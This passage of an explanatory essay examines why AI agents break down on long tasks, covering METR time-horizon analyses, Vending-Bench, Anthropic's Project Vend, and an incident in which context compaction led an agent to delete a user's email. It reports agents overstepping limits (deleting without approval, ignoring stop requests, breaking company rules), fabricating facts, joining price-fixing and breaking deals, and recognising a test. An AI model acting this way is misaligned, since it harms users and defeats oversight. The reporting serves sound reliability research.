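with *t* in minutes. This curve crosses 80% at 28 minutes, when the agent is already failing about half the hard tasks. It crosses 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, by which point the hard tasks contribute almost nothing. Both numbers are almost exactly those of Opus 4.5, although on every single task the agent has a constant half-life.

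Tasks of similar length can differ widely in difficulty for an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If these tasks were all equally hard for it, nearly all of them would have been solved on some attempts but not others.

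### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In early 2026 Ord gave up the constant half-life. What changed his mind was a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can get before success becomes unlikely. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises as a task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton found *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, and concluded that agents improve as they go rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. The lower human value would mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later.

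In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that *k* was below 1 for every model. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to that of other agents. A *k* of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon about 15% as long as the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the old prediction of 93, but still too long.

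The invented example above shows the problem with reading *k* this way. The failure rate on each task is constant, yet the combined curve looks like one with a falling rate, because most failures on the hard tasks happen at short lengths. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, and Hamilton warned that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger point that no curve of METR's usual form, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within a task.

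Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, which the curve cannot. If the rate is constant for a given task, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two separate one-hour runs as in a single two-hour run of the same kind of work, because either way it must work for two hours without failing. This remains true on average when some kinds of work are harder than others. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the single long run is more likely to succeed, and if the rate rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed.

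Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the original data, the comparison pointed to a rising rate. Zhao also cites a separate preprint in which the 50% horizon for succeeding on four out of four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding on a single attempt. A constant rate on each task would make it four times shorter.

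These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard kinds as short ones. On METR's newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Even if the pattern is real, it may mean only that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data therefore don't show whether agents get worse during a task. To find out, someone would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

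### The evidence that errors breed errors

Two studies from 2026 claim to have observed errors causing further errors. The larger, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were divided equally into those that take people up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

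In the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The slight rise at the end shows that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes could need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of that length needed 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

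Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than independent errors would make it fall, because an agent that has made a wrong turn tends to stay on it. Their baseline treats a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. An agent that completes a share *p* of short tasks should then complete *p*² of the medium and *p*⁴ of the long. They support the claim with two models, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones. Here the same baseline is applied to all ten, in per cent:

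| Model | Short, measured | Medium, predicted | Medium, measured | Long, predicted | Long, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
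| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 55.8 | 44.4 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Six of the ten models do worse than the baseline on medium tasks, though GLM-4.5 Air falls short by only 0.2 points. On long tasks, eight of the ten do better than it, including Mistral Nemo. The multipliers of two and four are also arbitrary. A very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as any short one. If errors accumulated in proportion to human time, DeepSeek V3 would complete about 17% of very long tasks, but it completed 79.8%.

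Agents could also beat the baseline without repairing their errors. If some short tasks are easier than others, the average of the fourth powers of their success rates is higher than the fourth power of their average success rate, so unequal difficulty lifts the measured figures above the prediction. This comparison therefore can't settle whether agents repair their errors.

The researchers also point to runs that ended before the agent finished even the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. An early mistake could cause that, but so could a harder first part. The harness also stopped any run that used up its 120,000 input tokens or reached its step limit, which is more likely on long tasks.

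The smaller study, Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), gave nine older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, artificial tasks that a program could check step by step. In one, the model keeps several account balances up to date through a series of transactions. In another, it applies a series of edits to a short string, and in a third, it follows a chain of hidden links by calling a tool at each one. Across the longer runs, average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that errors become more likely as a run goes on, and reports that agents rarely recovered after an error.

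If agents rarely recover from errors, the fall in accuracy isn't evidence that new errors become more likely. In a run of transactions, one wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if every later sum is correct. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each of 32 steps and never recovers. On average, it would be right at 76% of the first ten steps and 25% of the last ten. That is a much steeper fall than the measured one. A better test would be to measure the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier mistakes.

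The results on the chain of links are better evidence for a rising error rate. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 20% of the time on eight and 7% on sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, 20% at eight links would imply 45% at four, not 100%. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight links, which would imply 76% at sixteen, but it succeeded in 13%. The data are noisy, though. Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen links than on four, the opposite of what accumulating errors would produce. In 21% of all runs, the model wrote at least one reply that the harness could not read as a valid action, and this was more common on longer tasks.

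Mittal also compared a constant rate with other shapes of decline, and the constant rate fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rate accelerates. The study's projections for real work also don't follow from its formula. At its average per-step reliability of 0.61, an eight-step task should succeed about 2% of the time, but the study projects 42%.

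Errors can accumulate in inputs far too short for context rot to be the main problem. When Mittal gave models a shortened history on the artificial tasks, their success fell faster with the number of steps. Putting all the operations into a single prompt left the rate of decline about the same. The histories covered at most 32 operations, so they contained little irrelevant text, and shortening them removed working notes the models needed.

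### Why agents seldom repair their own mistakes

Early researchers hoped that language models could correct their mistakes by going over their work again, as people can. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had a model solve a problem, review its answer for mistakes, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a sample of grade-school maths problems right at first, 91.5% after one round of review, and 89.0% after two. The models often kept wrong answers and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

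In some earlier papers that reported gains from self-review, the researchers used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. An agent at work has no answer key, but it can get other outside feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. This helps because it contains information the model lacked when it made the mistake.

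A model can sometimes recognise its own mistake. Another paper from 2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked models questions that tend to draw an immediate wrong answer, such as whether a certain prime number is prime. A model would answer no and then give a false factorisation to support it. When the researchers presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Once "no" was in the text, a false factorisation became a likely continuation.

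Reasoning models, which appeared from late 2024, are better at correcting their own errors. Their developers train them to write out long reasoning before they answer, and reward them when the final answer is right. Models reach the right answer more often when they catch a mistake and start again, so this training makes that behavior more common. DeepSeek's researchers reported in January 2025 that a model trained this way began to stop and re-examine its own steps, although nobody had given it examples to copy. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% during the training, though some of that gain may have come from improvements other than self-checking.

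This kind of repair mostly happens before the model commits to a reply, and it gives less protection against an error from twenty steps earlier. A model can also notice a problem and not act on it. In Xia and colleagues' study, the search agent submitted Alaska's governor after writing in its reasoning that Alaska did not fit the clues.

An agent might be asked to find out why a program's tests fail. At step 8 the tests fail because the test database is empty, but the model writes that the date-reading code is broken. At step 9 it rewrites the date code, and the tests fail again. Because the history already blames the date code, the model is likely to conclude that its repair was incomplete and try another. By step 30 the history contains a dozen edits and remarks based on that diagnosis. The original error message is thousands of tokens back, and the harness may have deleted it to save space.

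The agent now treats the guess from step 8 as an established fact, like a misread stock figure in the paper-buying job. A new call given only the original error message might well diagnose the fault correctly, so starting again from the evidence often works better than asking the agent to reconsider. Running the whole job several times and taking a vote can also help, but only if the runs don't all make the same mistake.

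Letting the agent keep notes is not enough to solve this problem. In one of Khanal and colleagues' two harnesses, the model could save notes, which the software then showed it at every step. On the long and very long tasks, this made six of the ten models perform worse and had no measurable effect on the other four. The researchers attribute the decline to the extra steps and text the notes required. A wrong note would also reappear at every step, with the same effect as the wrong diagnosis.

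Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever an easy and reliable check exists. In the example, checking whether the database contained any records would have exposed the fault at step 8, while testing the finished program shows only that something is still wrong.

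## Agents left to run a vending business

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for months, at the start-up Andon Labs to test whether a model can keep up a long job whose parts are all easy. A simple check would have rescued most of the failed runs. The agent usually needed only to look in the storeroom again a few hours later.

### The simulated machine

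The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. To earn money, it has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email, wait a few days for delivery, set prices, keep the machine's twelve slots stocked and collect the cash. It handles email, search and accounts itself, and gives written instructions for physical work to a sub-agent that stands in for a human helper. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using facts about real companies. A formula sets each day's sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

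A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens, largely because the same history is sent again with each call. The harness gives the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes and look them up later. The score is net worth, which is the total of cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

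Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did the agent's job through a chat window for five hours. The last two columns give the average simulated day when sales stopped and the average simulated day when the history reached 30,000 tokens.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Sales stopped (day) | History full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
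| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | never | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

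Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average combines very different results. Only three of its five runs made a profit, so those three must have averaged about $3,370, four times the person's result. In the best run, the agent tracked each product's average daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person never did. In the worst, it sold nothing. All five runs started with the same weights, money and instructions. The person played only once, so their result can't show how much people vary, although they thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of runs.

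### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most breakdowns started with a delivery. After placing an order, an agent received an email with the expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had come, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because the goods were not in the storeroom. A person would wait for the email confirming the delivery or try again in the afternoon.

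In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake. It then misremembered the rule for when the business failed as ten days without sales, rather than ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts. It wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

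The simulation has no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. Having recorded the business as closed, the agent treated the fee as an unauthorised charge. It complained to "all departments" at message 311, and at message 359 it emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an automated theft. Whenever the agent replies without a tool call, the harness prompts it to continue its mission. The agent refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter was one for the police. It then produced an imitation of an FBI database entry, followed by a notice claiming that the laws of physics made the business's existence impossible. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

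Partway through, the agent counted $24 "stolen" and $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Each message follows fairly sensibly from the one before, and only the first two assumptions were wrong. The reminder to continue contained no information about the stock or the rules, so the model couldn't use it to correct those assumptions. As the run went on, the agent's own announcements probably made up more and more of the latest 30,000 tokens.

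Other models also failed, but in different ways. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones, and later began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not carry out. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed him daily threats of legal action and shortened his deadline from 30 days to one second.

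A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages on other things, including a request to write a screenplay about a vending machine. It eventually began to narrate its own situation as a story, and while doing so it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for most of the run. It noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. This ended the loop, and it stocked the machine and made some sales.

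### Whether the agents ran out of room

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the agents' growing histories cannot fully explain why they broke down. If they did, the agents should have collapsed while their histories were still growing, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history reached the limit, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

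That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model's average and lowest results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. This higher correlation doesn't show that a full history causes breakdowns either, since an agent that uses few tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both dates later.

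In an experiment with GPT-4o mini, performance still fell over time when the agent saw only its latest 10,000 tokens, so breakdowns don't need a long input. But agents that saw more of their history did worse than agents that saw less, as context rot would predict. Longer inputs may therefore make mistakes more likely without determining when they happen. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), separates the length of a task from the amount of text a model can take in, and Vending-Bench is a clear example of a very long task done with a short input.

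The failures in Vending-Bench are better described as confusion than fatigue. Fatigue would make performance decline as the work accumulated, but the same model could fail within three weeks in one run and keep to a good strategy throughout another. The failures usually began with a wrong assumption about a delivery. The delivery email might have helped the agent that wrote to the FBI, but rest would not have.

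All the models used fewer tools per day as the simulation went on, especially after about day 120, which does look like tiring. For the two best models, Backlund and Petersson attribute this mostly to averaging, because fewer runs were still active by then. Only o3-mini spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day. When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini also got stuck waiting, and it sold no more than before.

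### A real shop

In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, which could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

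Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced an end to the employee discount codes, then brought them back within days. According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

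Claudius's largest single loss came from a craze for tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. The harness was partly at fault because, according to Vedomosti, it gave the agent no way to look up what it had paid for an item, and even an alert human shopkeeper would make the same mistake without invoices.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent a series of emails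 to Anthropic's security staff.

The episode ended when Claudius worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to work. As in Vending-Bench, a made-up fact entered the history, the agent invented more to defend it when contradicted, and it began writing to the authorities. Unlike Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had recovered by noticing a true date, Claudius recovered by inventing a story that happened to allow it to be an AI again. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off, but it mentions that the setup misled the agent in some ways, such as by telling it that Slack messages were email.

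### What changed in the second phase

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December, used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent also had new tools, including a customer database, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for checking prices and delivery times, reminders, and links for collecting payment before ordering. It had to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices went up, waiting times got longer, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London.

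Anthropic counts the forced checks among the most effective changes, but it altered the shop continuously without clearly separating the phases, and no comparison separates the effect of the model from that of the tools or the procedure. Anthropic also notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so human fatigue may account for some of the improvement.

Another change was the addition of a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of its blind spots.

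The pair also fell into a new kind of loop, and on some nights they messaged each other until morning with ever grander congratulations on the shop's "eternal transcendence". According to one message, the session had lasted 12 hours 47 minutes. Each agent's praise became the other's input, and no customer or delivery interrupted them. Stricter instructions eventually stopped the loop. The remaining failures came mostly from gullibility. The two agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. During a staff vote on a name for the manager, Claudius believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that the colleague who had suggested the name was the new chief executive.

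Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited the same weakness when they ran a version of the shop in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among the shop's purchases. The shop went broke, as its customers had intended.

### Larger profits in 2026

Andon Labs has since replaced its simulation with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a run covers a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, swap goods or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

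In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, and models still have much room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs, calculated without a person playing the game, that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

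The leaderboard gives each model's average and margin, but not its lowest result or how many of its runs stalled. The margin can still rule out an early collapse for at least one of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra's margin is $1,074 over five runs. If one of those runs had collapsed early and finished with about $500, the standard deviation would be above $7,000 and the standard error above $3,000, so none of them can have collapsed that way. The same test is inconclusive for Claude Opus 5, which has an average of $11,182 and a margin of $2,094. Andon Labs also observes that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

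Early collapse seems to have become rarer among the best agents, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made no profit in two of its five runs. The tools also improved, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the models. A stall in the last few weeks of a run would hardly affect the balance, and the margins don't indicate whether an agent got into a loop and recovered.

Profits are a poor guide to breakdowns. Andon Labs attributes high scores partly to good purchase prices, which depend on bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark with many sites, argues more generally that final results reveal little about why agents fail. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It had a weak memory for earlier events, placed small orders that didn't qualify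 for wholesale prices, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. The suspicion was largely correct, since the simulation deliberately includes bankruptcies and dishonest suppliers, but it made the model run the business timidly.

Most of the misconduct that Andon Labs reports from 2026 requires an agent to understand its situation accurately. In a version of the test where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 joined price-fixing agreements and broke eleven of its deals with competitors, according to Inc. Russia. An agent has to keep track of a deal to profit from breaking it. Inc. Russia also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regard the test more as a source of observations than as a firm basis for comparing reliability.

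Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent called Luna manages two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives its budget as $100,000 and its rent as $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper's account of a September visit, when the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The rent is about $247 a day, compared with $2 in the simulation. A badly chosen range of goods would be enough to cause such losses, even if the agent was not confused.

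## An instruction lost when an agent summarised its own history

The vending agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their histories, because the harness cut off anything older. Most harnesses for long jobs instead compact the older text: the model summarises it, sometimes reducing a day's work to a page, and continues from the summary. In February 2026 one such summary apparently left out the instruction that protected a user's email.

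### The inbox

Summer Yue, a director at Meta, works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. She had been testing OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can work for its user around the clock, on a Mac mini. After it did well on a small practice inbox, she gave it her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails without her approval.

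Yue described the episode in posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Her screenshot shows the agent's commands searching the mailbox and moving old messages to the trash. In a comment on one command, the agent wrote that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on its keep list, and in another comment it wrote "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

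Yue said that her "real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is her own diagnosis, not the result of a published investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rests on one Business Insider article and states cautiously that the agent "attempted to delete" emails and that Yue "reportedly" had to end it from the Mac mini. Neither account gives the number of messages she lost, if any.

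The commands fit her diagnosis. The agent still had a keep list and a cut-off date, so it had kept track of the job and lost only the instruction to wait.

A lost instruction would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored four messages that arrived afterwards. The ordinary agent loop may explain that. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a line-by-line version of the loop, in which the program collects the user's next message only after the model has stopped requesting tools. A message sent during the job waits in a queue, and the model doesn't read it until the job ends. It isn't known whether OpenClaw worked this way that evening.

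### How compaction works

In a typical harness, compaction takes these steps.

1. Before each call, the harness compares the length of the history with a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window. Some designers set the threshold lower because of context rot.
2. When the history passes the threshold, the harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed prompt that requests a summary.
3. The model writes the summary, usually a few hundred words.
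4. The harness builds a new, short input out of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the summary. Some harnesses add the most recent messages.
5. The model takes its next step from this input. Its weights are the same as before, but the summary is now its only record of the older history.
6. When the new history passes the threshold, the harness repeats the procedure. The second summary covers the first summary and whatever followed it, not the original text.

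Some harnesses try milder measures before they summarise the history. Claude Code shortens bulky tool results, and OpenCode, another coding tool, can delete old ones.

The harness normally keeps the full transcript on disk, so it could write a fresh summary from the original at every step. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens would cost $8 and writing a long summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $5. The writing would take about 26 minutes at about 65 tokens a second. This is too slow and expensive to do before every reply, so deployed agents carry the old summary forward, along with its omissions.

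The wording of the prompt in step 2 partly explains what gets lost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduce the default prompt that Anthropic publishes for developers. It gives continuity as the summary's purpose and requests anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." An instruction to wait for approval does not fit any of these named categories. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a model writing a summary keeps whatever it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to do the task correctly.

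A rule that an agent obeys also leaves little trace in its history. After reading 300 emails, an agent has written hundreds of remarks about newsletters and expired offers, and probably none about not having deleted anything. The instruction appears once, at the start of the history, so a summary that gave each topic space in proportion to its length would barely mention it.

Leaving out a restriction can also change the goal. "Suggest what you would delete, and wait for me" shortens naturally to "clean up the inbox", and a model that reads only the second version could reasonably start deleting emails.

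A model may leave the user's rules out of its summary even when the prompt asks for them. OpenClaw's prompt, which Wang and colleagues also reproduce, has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences" for any requirement the user has mentioned.

### Testing the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation to see whether compaction could cause such deletions. They filled a mailbox with 460 messages totalling about 157,000 tokens, most of them from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could list, read and delete mail. They told it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what it would delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, using OpenClaw's prompt. Whenever the agent paused, a script replied with something like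 "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

The researchers took 20 runs up to the compaction and continued each one five times with different phrases, for 100 sessions in total. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. They did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it had survived (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries. The results still show that compaction can produce what Yue described, though with a different model from hers.

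"Keep going" is an ambiguous reply to a list of suggested deletions, and an agent that no longer has the rule could take it for consent. The same replies had caused no deletions while the rule was still in the history.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect across seven models, with shorter histories and simulated tools. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a long stretch of harmless work before receiving a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so no judge had to interpret the result. Chen ran each of the nine rules three times per model in each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in all. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule under the three conditions relevant here, with 27 episodes per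 model in each condition.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Every model obeyed the rule while the rule was in its context. DeepSeek did worse with the compacted history than with no rule at all, but the gap was 16 episodes against 10 and may be due to chance. Chen attributes the difference to summaries that present the forbidden request as normal pending work.

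Chen then had another model judge whether the rule was still in the summaries from five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was lost. Those totals include summaries from conditions designed to make the loss more likely. In a check on 81 episodes with three judges voting, the figures were 0% and 40%. Both 38% and 40% are near the 47% for agents that never received the rule, as one would expect if losing the rule is the whole cause.

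Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points for the five company rules and 6 for the four safety norms. Among the company rules, the rise was 67 points for a rule that all emails must be in English, 62 for the ban on outside recipients and 43 for a $100 spending limit. Among the safety norms, it was 14 points for deleting a production database, 10 for reading a secret login key, and zero for disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and compaction doesn't change the weights that hold this training. But a model can't learn in training that a particular company caps purchases at $100. Yue's instruction was like the company rules, since deleting old mail for its owner is an ordinary service.

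To find out which part of the system caused the violations, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of violations on the five company rules, with 15 episodes for each combination of models.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

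GLM had looked like the most obedient model, but it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. GLM's own summaries kept the other two agents mostly within the rules. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. That is a little too strong, because the agent's own caution still makes a difference once a rule is gone. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules in 33% of episodes and DeepSeek in 93%.

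Chen also checked whether length alone could explain the violations. GLM never broke a rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rules 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary of that history, and never when Chen put it back. The history was too short to test for context rot, but comparing the two summaries isolates the effect of the missing rule.

The headline figure of 30% depends on how much the harness compresses the text, and Chen deliberately set a small word limit. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the rule survived 88% of the time instead of 23%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. After four successive compactions, the violation rate rose to 78%.

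### How often rules disappear

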